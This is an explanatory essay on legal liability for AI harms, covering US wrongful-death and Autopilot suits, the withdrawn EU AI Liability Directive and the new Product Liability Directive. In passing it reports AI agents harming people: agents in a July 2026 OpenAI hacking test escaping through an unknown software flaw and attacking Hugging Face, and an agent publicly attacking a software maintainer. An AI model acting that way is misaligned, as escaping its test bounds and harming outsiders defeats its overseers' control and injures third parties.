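The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the Raines' claim that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This would be a strong argument under Hand's formula, because a precaution the company already owns should cost little to extend.

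The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The group, which includes *Raine*, had grown to 33 suits by 1 December and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question in the litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service.

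A similar suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is going ahead in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state cases. He refused on 13 April 2026, citing "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). State and federal courts could therefore answer the same question about the same chatbot differently.

### Benavides v. Tesla

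The largest award so far concerns a driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that the company had not warned drivers adequately.

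In August 2025 a federal jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

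Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. They want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the punitive award to $127.8 million and the total from $242.6 million to $170.4 million. Business groups also filed a brief, listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objecting that the verdict imposes a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in July 2026.

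*Benavides* is good evidence that a jury can apply ordinary tort rules to a partly automated system and divide responsibility between a person and a manufacturer. It is weaker evidence that juries can do the same for AI agents, because the jurors could easily picture what McGee and the car each did wrong. The claimants also needed some luck, as an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist. The judge later sanctioned Tesla for this.

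### The case for leaving it to judges

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson says he thinks legislatures should mostly leave new technology to existing general rules. He describes how people first marvel at an invention such as the printing press, the elevator or the chatbot, then fear it, and finally legislate. The resulting statutes tend to fit the technology of the moment, and agencies are slow to update them. Large companies help write the rules and can afford to follow them, so the rules protect them from smaller competitors. Judges decide after the harm has happened, so they don't have to guess how a technology will develop.

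Much of Dickinson's argument is persuasive. A statute on bottled drinks would not have covered cars or chatbots, while lawyers can use *Donoghue* against the makers of all three. But the history is less favourable to judges than Dickinson suggests. The French rule on things arose from accidents at work and on the road, and parliament eventually passed a separate statute for each, in 1898 and 1985. Courts often apply general rules to new machines until so many people are hurt that a legislature acts.

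The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is similarly confident about English law. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects AI to cause no greater difficulty than earlier new technologies did, and expects judges to extend existing law step by step by analogy.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, agree that tort law has an important role, but they don't think one rule will suit every kind of AI harm. They propose different approaches for different harms and say the critical question is whether tort law can use them side by side. They also examine how regulation and insurance would affect the result. Sharkey (2024) argued in an earlier essay, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that few approaches are as promising as product liability, which focuses on defects in the AI product itself.

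In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) offers judges a way to decide when to apply enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. Courts would ask what kind of risk remains after reasonable precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Under this test, some physical injuries qualify, but losses from financial advice do not, because a market crash hits everyone at once and no insurer could cover it. American judges already have a precedent, since they impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

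### Why the precedent may never come

Judges can only change the law if somebody brings them a suitable case and doesn't settle it. Suppose that a developer faces 1,000 similar claims of €50,000 each, and that a ruling against it would raise the chance of losing each claim from 10% to 40%. The ruling would cost it about €15 million on average:

1,000 × €50,000 × (40% − 10%) = €15,000,000

The developer would therefore benefit from paying the first claimant far more than €50,000 to drop the case, and the claimant would usually be right to accept. As a result, companies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so published decisions are more favourable to defendants than the claims as a whole.

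Tesla's record fits this pattern, although it doesn't prove the motive. The company won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025), and settled several other fatal cases in secret. After the *Benavides* verdict, it settled one fatal case about a month before trial. Carscoops reports that in 2026, less than two months before a 26 October trial date, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a parked fire truck. The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit* describes another undisclosed settlement, over the death of a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car.

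Settlements compensate victims, often sooner than a trial would. Garcia's case ended 15 months after she filed it, while the Benavides family was still waiting on an appeal seven years after the crash. But later victims then have to argue the same legal question again.

Some defendants go to trial rather than settle. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, notes that Character.AI and Google settled just as social media companies were about to face a jury. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls the verdict a significant precedent and urges California's courts to treat such features as products. The verdict may well influence settlement talks, but jury verdicts do not bind other courts.

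A trial judge's ruling in California does not set a rule that other courts must follow. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge allowed a strict product liability claim because the plaintiffs had alleged that the Uber app was a product. The judge also refused to consider other trial court decisions, saying they have "no precedential value". California could therefore have dozens of trial court rulings on whether software is a product without having a binding rule.

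Arbitration clauses keep other cases out of court. Many technology companies' terms require American customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision is usually confidential and sets no precedent. These clauses bind only people who agreed to them, so they would not cover Benavides and Angulo, who were standing by the road, or the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post. Paying customers are most likely to lose the chance to sue in court. In France, consumers can generally ignore these clauses.

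Slow appeals cause a different problem in AI cases because the technology changes quickly. The Eleventh Circuit is reviewing a verdict about a car that crashed in 2019. A ruling in 2027 may offer little guidance on how a careful company should design the systems it sells then. A decision about who owes a duty to whom would still be useful, because legal questions stay relevant longer than engineering ones.

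Until such decisions come, neither injured people nor developers know which rule will apply. A person with a €5,000 loss is unlikely to pay a lawyer to argue a new question, and a small developer may stay out of medicine because no insurer can price the risk. Judges also normally apply a new rule to the case in front of them, as in *Teffaine*, where the tug's owner had to pay under a reading of the code that hardly any court had accepted when the engine exploded.

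Ramakrishnan has a more fundamental objection to relying on tort law for the most advanced models. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what these models might do, and he calls some effects of tort liability "actively perverse". A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings also creates evidence that it could foresee the harm, as OpenAI did when its staff recorded the warning signs in May and June. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to examine models before they cause harm.

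### Which judges can move faster?

Common-law judges seem freer to change the rules, since they made most of them and the highest court can replace them, as California's did in *Li*. But they have to wait longer for the chance. The UK Supreme Court decides well under 100 cases a year, while France's Court of Cassation hears thousands of civil appeals. In the United States, a decision by one state's highest court does not bind the others, and the highest court in Massachusetts did not fully accept *MacPherson* until 1946, 30 years after New York's decided the case.

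In theory, French judges have less freedom. The code forbids them to lay down general rules, and a lower court may refuse to follow the Court of Cassation, as the Lyon court did in *Jand'heur*. In practice, the French articles are worded so broadly that the Court of Cassation can change how it interprets them without overruling anything.

German judges have been much more reluctant to create strict liability. In 1908 a storm tore a Zeppelin airship from its moorings near Stuttgart and injured a spectator. The claimant asked the courts to apply the strict liability that already covered railways. The Imperial Court refused in 1912 because it thought only the legislature could extend such a rule to a new machine. Parliament passed an air traffic statute in 1922. German courts would probably give a victim of an AI agent the same answer today, although they may still ease the burden of proof.

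Several countries have ways to get an answer sooner. An American federal court can ask a state's highest court to settle a question of state law, so the Eleventh Circuit could ask the Supreme Court of Florida about product defects. A French trial judge who faces a new and difficult question that affects many cases can ask the Court of Cassation for an opinion, which is due within three months. Since October 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been able to select a leading case and publish its view of the law even if the parties settle. But the case must already have reached that court, so the procedure would not help with a dispute like *Garcia*, which ended before any appeal.

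## The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault-based claims over harm caused by AI. It could have given courts in every member state some of the same answers. A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law, and it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. The proposal never got that agreement. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025, and a year later members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were asking for it to be revived.

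In 2020 Parliament voted for a resolution by the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* timeline. In the Commission's public consultation that followed, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most of the businesses that replied thought it disproportionate. Rules that only made proof easier had more support, particularly among small companies. The Commission chose those rules and left strict liability to a review five years after the member states' deadline for adopting them. It explained in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that AI products that could put the public at large at risk were "not yet widely available on the market".

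### What stayed with national law

The proposal covered fault-based tort claims and created no new claim. A victim would have sued under Article 1240 in France or § 823 in Germany, as before. National law would still have determined what counts as fault, which losses are recoverable, the standard of proof and how liability is divided among several defendants. Member states could also keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims, such as the French rule on liability for things.

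The Commission was concerned that a victim may find it close to impossible to prove the link between a person's careless act and the AI system's output. It also expected countries to start writing their own rules if the EU did nothing, and noted that the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability.

### Article 3: access to evidence

The AI Act makes developers and deployers of high-risk systems keep documents and logs, but it gives an injured person no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let judges order their disclosure.

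The victim would first have had to ask the developer or deployer for the evidence. If the company refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure before deciding whether to sue, provided she presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The judge could order the company to disclose or preserve evidence, but only as far as was necessary and proportionate, and could restrict who saw trade secrets. Once she had sued, the judge could also order companies that were not defendants to disclose evidence, but only if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

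If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care, as the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could still have disproved this. The presumption would not have applied if the defendant had only ignored the victim's original request, and it would not have established causation.

### Article 4: the presumed link

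Article 4 split causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and one from the output to the damage. The court would presume the link between fault and output if three conditions were met:

- The claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this damage, or the court presumed the breach under Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
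- The claimant proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

A developer's failure to file documents with an authority would not have met these conditions in a claim for physical injury. Letting a system operate outside its permitted area could have met them, if the damage happened outside that area.

The details depended on the system and the defendant. The 2022 text called deployers "users". The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), updated to match the final AI Act, replaced that term.

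| Situation | Special rule |
|---|---|
| Claim against the developer of a high-risk system | Only breaches of certain AI Act duties count: data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, corrective action |
| Claim against the deployer of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions for use or feeding in irrelevant data counts, and breaches of other duties can count too |
| Any claim over a high-risk system | No presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably get enough evidence and expertise |
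| Any claim over another system | Presumption only if the judge finds the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Claim against a private person | Presumption only if that person materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had to set them and failed to |

The defendant could always rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

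### A stroke patient and a triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. A 38-year-old woman arrives with early signs of a stroke, the tool ranks her as non-urgent, and no doctor sees her for four hours. She loses the use of one arm, with damages of €200,000. She suspects that the developer trained the tool on too few younger stroke patients. The AI Act classes emergency triage tools as high-risk, so she could have used both articles.

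She asks the developer for its records on the training data, and it refuses. She takes her medical file to court, with a neurologist's opinion that her symptoms were obviously urgent, and the judge orders disclosure. If the developer still refuses, the court presumes that the data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria. If it complies, she has to prove that they did not, probably with an expert who can interpret the records.

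If they show that almost none of the patients in the data were under 50, it is reasonably likely that the gap affected her ranking, and the court presumes that it did. The developer could rebut this presumption by retraining the tool on better data and showing that it still ranks her as non-urgent.

She still has to prove that the ranking caused the delay, and the department may have been so full that she would have waited four hours anyway. She also has to prove that prompt treatment would have saved her arm.

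Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that the poor data lowered her ranking, a 90% chance that the ranking caused the delay and an 80% chance that earlier treatment would have saved the arm. If these chances are independent, the probability that the developer's fault caused her loss is:

60% × 90% × 80% ≈ 43%

With the first link presumed, it rises to 90% × 80% = 72%. Judges seldom multiply probabilities like this, but the figures show how much the presumption would depend on national law:

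| Standard of proof | Without the presumption | With the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | €0 | €200,000 |
| Near-certainty (Germany) | €0 | €0 |
| Payment in proportion to probability (Belgium) | about €86,000 | €144,000 |

The directive might also not have covered her claim at all, because the Commission did not want it to apply when an AI system only gives advice and a person makes the decision. The Commission reasoned that a claimant can trace the damage to that person's decision, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. In many hospitals, the directive would not have applied because a nurse would see the tool's ranking and could overrule it. The AI Act requires developers to make such human oversight possible for high-risk systems.

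The Commission's reasoning works if the patient sues the hospital over the nurse's decision, but not if she sues the developer, because she still has to find out why the tool ranked her so low. The nurse may also have been reasonable to trust the tool, in which case only the developer is at fault.

### The case against the directive

The most detailed criticism came in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had requested from a law professor. Bertolini (2025) doubted that making proof easier was the right remedy at all.

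Bertolini first objected that the proposal interfered with national definitions of fault, despite the Commission's assurances. Article 4 treated fault as the breach of a rule of conduct, but in some countries a court decides whether a doctor was at fault by asking what it could expect of that doctor in those circumstances. Bertolini feared that courts would judge a doctor who used an AI diagnostic tool, and was therefore a deployer, only on whether she had followed the tool's instructions, while judging a colleague without the tool on everything he did. This danger seems smaller than he suggests. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis and then decides for herself would usually fall outside the directive, and the Commission expressly let courts consider a deployer's other duties.

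Bertolini's objection to splitting causation is stronger. Suppose a partly automated car leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle, and nobody knows whether the driver or the software was steering. If a court treats the whole car as the AI system, its "output" obviously caused the damage, and the manufacturer or driver is close to strictly liable. If the claimant has to show that the software was steering, she must prove the hardest part of her case before the presumption can help her. He calls this circular. The split works much better when the output is a separate, recorded event, such as a triage ranking or a rejected job application.

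Bertolini also thought that only breaches of AI-specific rules would trigger the presumption. Under the Commission's text, that is true for developers of high-risk systems, but in other cases a breach of the ordinary duty of reasonable care can also trigger it.

Bertolini's practical objection is hard to answer. Claimants would pay for lawyers and experts to obtain a presumption that the defendant could then rebut. It might also be unclear which rules applied, because a company can conclude that its system is not high-risk and a court can later disagree. He expected people with small claims to give up, and others to use national strict liability rules where they could.

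The European Parliament published a study of the directive on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission had approved its withdrawal. The study compared four options and ranked keeping the directive unchanged below withdrawing it, because an ineffective EU law would leave national differences in place and hinder a better one. It also rejected withdrawal, and instead favoured strict liability for high-risk systems or, failing that, a single European fault rule for them.

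Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the proposed directive by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May 2025 (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). The committee considered it redundant alongside the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios without market data (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*).

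### What its defenders answered

The AI Liability Directive would have overlapped with the new Product Liability Directive for consumers injured by defective software. The Product Liability Directive gives them similar help with disclosure and proof, and they do not have to show fault. But it mainly protects individuals against certain kinds of damage and makes manufacturers pay. The AI Liability Directive would also have covered claims by companies, claims against deployers and any loss that national law compensates. Voss accepted in July 2024 that the two overlapped but saw enough "loopholes" to justify continuing, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

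The proposal was meant to help people like the stroke patient, who can already sue the developer for negligence but may lose because the developer has the evidence. At a hearing in January 2025, a Liberal MEP said that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover (Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). This misses the proposal's purpose, because existing law does cover her case.

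Defenders also denied that the directive was red tape. Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, argued that it would apply only after harm had occurred and would not require companies to change how they design or build AI (Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*). He conceded that companies would probably need insurance. He is right that the directive would not have directly required such changes, but a company that expects judges to order disclosure of its records will spend money keeping them organized.

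Both sides claimed to be preventing fragmentation. Voss warned that, without the directive, companies would face a "patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" (Euronews (2025)). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive itself would have led to different rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, since member states could have added to the directive and would have kept their own definitions of fault and damage. But those differences remain without the directive. Her argument is a better reason for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, than for withdrawing the directive and replacing it with nothing. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), published by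 the Brussels think tank CEPS two weeks after the Commission announced its plan to withdraw the directive, called for such a regulation.

### Why the Commission gave up

Parliament and the Council had suspended work on the directive until they finished the AI Act, and they resumed it after the Commission's July 2024 update. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing, and Voss planned to publish a draft report in June. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal among its planned withdrawals, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*).

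Many people suspected American pressure. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports that Virkkunen denied any connection in an interview with the *Financial Times* and said that the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. One MEP complained of pressure from both industry and "global allies" (Euronews (2025)).

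The evidence does not settle why the Commission withdrew the directive. LexisNexis reports that it was added to the withdrawal list at the last minute, after Virkkunen had pressed for it. This suggests that the decision was political, but does not show whose political interests drove it. National governments had shown little enthusiasm from the start, and industry groups had been lobbying against the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. The Commission's official reason, that no agreement was foreseeable, was a prediction, because neither Parliament nor the Council had yet taken a position that the other could reject.

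Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to include an updated version of the directive in its package to simplify digital laws (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). The Commission did not do so. Its formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

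### The October 2026 debate

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents revived discussion of AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 Virkkunen repeatedly said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Benifei replied that fines under the Act may punish a company without compensating anyone.

Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October, and much of the discussion was about liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers.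 She wanted a new act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet and the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

The centre-right was divided, however. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Voss, who belongs to the same group as Kokalari, called for international inspections of AI with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Jozef Síkela, representing the Commission, said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" in the Council. He pointed to the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, which cover some aspects of liability. The Commission does not appear to have made a new proposal by early December 2026.

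### What victims lost

Nobody harmed by AI so far has lost a claim because of the withdrawal, since the directive would have covered damage only from 2028 at the earliest. Voss had hoped for a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. Member states would then have had two years after the directive took effect to write it into national law, and it would have covered only damage that happened after that deadline. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply at about the same time, and without them a claimant could not have used Article 4 against the developer of a high-risk system.

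The directive would also have helped Hugging Face very little. Agents in an internal hacking test are not obviously a high-risk system, so Article 3 would probably not have applied. Hugging Face doesn't need a presumption of causation either, because causation is one of the easier parts of its case to prove. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing would be a new law with a different purpose.

The loss is more serious for some future victims. Of the four people harmed by one careless developer, the rejected job applicant would have gained most from the directive. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and she otherwise has little chance of learning why it rejected her. But she would have gained nothing if a recruiter had read the software's ranking and made the decision. The architect whose files an agent deleted would have had no right to the agent's logs, because a marketing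 company's agent is not high-risk. The investor would still have recovered nothing from the developer in Germany. The patient who received the wrong dose can sue the developer under product liability law, so the directive would mainly have helped her against the hospital.

The proposal relied on national fault rules, so it would have helped claimants most where those rules are broad. In France, easier proof would have helped with almost any kind of loss. In Germany, it would often have helped claimants prove cases that would still have failed for other reasons, and the near-certainty standard would have remained. The presumption would also have added less in Belgium, which already lets victims recover in proportion to the probability of causation.

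Article 3 was probably the more valuable half of the directive. Even victims who can prove causation without a presumption need the defendant's records to do so, and French, German and Belgian judges have only limited powers to order disclosure.

Any member state can still adopt the two articles. A national legislature would know which definition of fault the presumption had to fit, and it could extend the rules to claims against developers where a nurse or recruiter relied on the system's advice. If several countries did this, companies would face different rules in each, which the Commission had proposed the directive to prevent.

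## Product liability for software

Unlike the AI Liability Directive, which was proposed alongside it, the new Product Liability Directive became law. Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 2024, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but left unclear whether software was a product.

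The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs a family's heating. The agent learns the family's habits and controls the boiler from the company's servers. In its second winter, it switches the heating off while the family is away, and the pipes freeze and burst, causing €30,000 of water damage. Under a general clause, the family would have to show what a careful company would have done differently, whereas under the directive they can concentrate on what the agent did.

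### What counts as a product

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the heating agent is a product even though the family never received a copy of it. The directive defines products to include software, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) list AI systems as an example and cover software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

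But information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on.

A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify. The developer could argue that the information caused the harm. The user could reply that the advice came from running the software, and the recitals mention damage that software causes "through its execution". The user's argument seems better, since the newspaper printed what a person had written, while the chatbot's answer depends on how the developer built it. But the Court of Justice may have to settle this.

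### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has others design or make it, or puts their own name on it. This includes an AI developer, and also a shop that sells the heating agent under its own brand, even if it wrote none of the code.

If the heating company built its agent on another developer's language model, the model is a component. When a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the family can claim the full €30,000 from either company. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the heating company's instructions.

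Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. A firm that retrains a published model to give medical advice and sells the result would probably qualify.

Most leading AI developers are outside the EU. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This helps more with imported robots than with cloud software, because a customer who signs up directly on an American website may not have dealt with any importer.

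A deployer that only uses an AI system is not a manufacturer. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian consultant who builds his own software, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. Clients who lose money because of a wrong letter still have to rely on the ordinary liability rules.

### When a learning system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety rather than quality, so a heating agent that only wastes gas is not defective. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so the heating company could not avoid liability by stating in its terms that AI can make mistakes.

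Judges must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. In a negligence case, the heating company could argue that nobody could have expected its agent to turn off the heating in freezing weather. Under the directive, that argument is not a defence, though the company may be able to use the much narrower defence that the defect was undiscoverable.

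Some wrong outputs do not show a defect, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. The heating agent is an easy case because even cheap thermostats protect against frost. A diagnostic tool that misses two cancers in 100 when radiologists miss four is a much harder case. A court that looks at the average would find the tool safe, but one that looks at the individual patient might say she was entitled to expect it to find an obvious tumour. The individual approach seems right when any radiologist would have seen the tumour, because a good average does not make such a mistake acceptable. It would go too far if it treated every missed cancer as a defect.

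The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so the patient could not win just by pointing to a rival tool that misses only one cancer in 100.

The recitals allow a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, an approach the Court of Justice had accepted for pacemakers in 2015. The first customer to prove a defect in an AI system could therefore make the case much easier for everyone else who uses the same version. This would work less well for a system that had adapted itself to each household.

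### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, once the family has sued and presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That can include documents it has to compile from existing data, and the judge can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The family could therefore ask for a readable account of what the agent did that night instead of millions of log entries. To protect trade secrets, the judge can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing.

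Unlike the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, Article 9 lets national law govern requests made before a lawsuit or to companies that are not defendants.

Article 10 then helps with proof:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
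| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, cause or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The family could probably rely on an obvious malfunction, since a heating system that lets pipes freeze has plainly failed.

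The rule about mandatory safety requirements will matter more once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. According to the recitals, the rule covers products that lack a legally required ability to log their own operation. A court hearing a product claim would therefore presume a defect if the log were missing, although a missing log rarely helps in a fault claim.

The last row of the table is the most useful for opaque systems. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. In the earlier example, a triage tool wrongly ranked a stroke patient as non-urgent, and there was a 72% chance that the ranking caused her to lose the use of her arm. That would not satisfy a German judge who needs near-certainty. But if the ranking shows that the tool was defective, and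 the judge accepts that the causal link is excessively difficult to prove, the directive requires her to show only that the link is likely. She could then receive the full €200,000 in Germany, where she would have received nothing under the AI Liability Directive.

The developer would object that the uncertainty is mostly about how busy the hospital was, which has nothing to do with technical complexity, and a judge might agree. But the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming a nurse who failed to correct the ranking, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce what a manufacturer owes.

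### Updates and control

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on the market. Article 11 keeps this defence but removes it for defects in software, including updates, as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it never does. The heating agent learned the faulty behaviour in its second year, but the company cannot use the defence because it ran the agent on its own servers.

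A manufacturer is also liable if a product is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety. The directive does not require manufacturers to provide updates, so a company may stop supporting an old product, but it risks liability if it does. If the company supplied a fix and the injured person carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

Control over an open-weight model is less clear. The developer cannot change the copies on other people's computers, but it can publish a corrected version for them to download. If that counts as being able to supply updates, the developer might be liable for safety problems that appear years after release.

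Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. When an update or continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, it counts as a new product and the ten-year period restarts.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. In a 1997 case about the British version of this defence, an adviser to the Court of Justice argued that it would be unfair to expect a European manufacturer to have read research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

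A 1995 German judgment suggests that AI developers will often fail if they argue in their defence that nobody can discover every fault in a large model. The Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar defence from a mineral water company after one of its bottles exploded and injured a child. No inspection could have found the tiny crack in the bottle, but the industry knew that bottles could have such cracks. Similarly, a developer may not be able to predict which question will lead its chatbot to invent a dangerous answer, but it knows that chatbots invent answers.

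If a software manufacturer keeps control of its product after release, the defence also requires it to show that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period. A research paper that reveals the defect a year after release can therefore defeat the defence.

AI is making more defects discoverable. According to OpenAI, the agents in the July 2026 incident got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. If that flaw had led to a product claim, the vendor could not have relied only on its being unknown, because the agents had found it. The vendor could still have argued that nobody outside OpenAI had access to the model, but that argument fails once models of similar ability are on sale.

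Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also exclude it for new categories of products, such as medical AI, if they justify this and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), kept the defence.

### What the directive leaves out

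Only natural persons can claim, though someone who takes over a person's claim, such as an insurer that has paid for the damage, can sue in their place. The directive covers three types of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work

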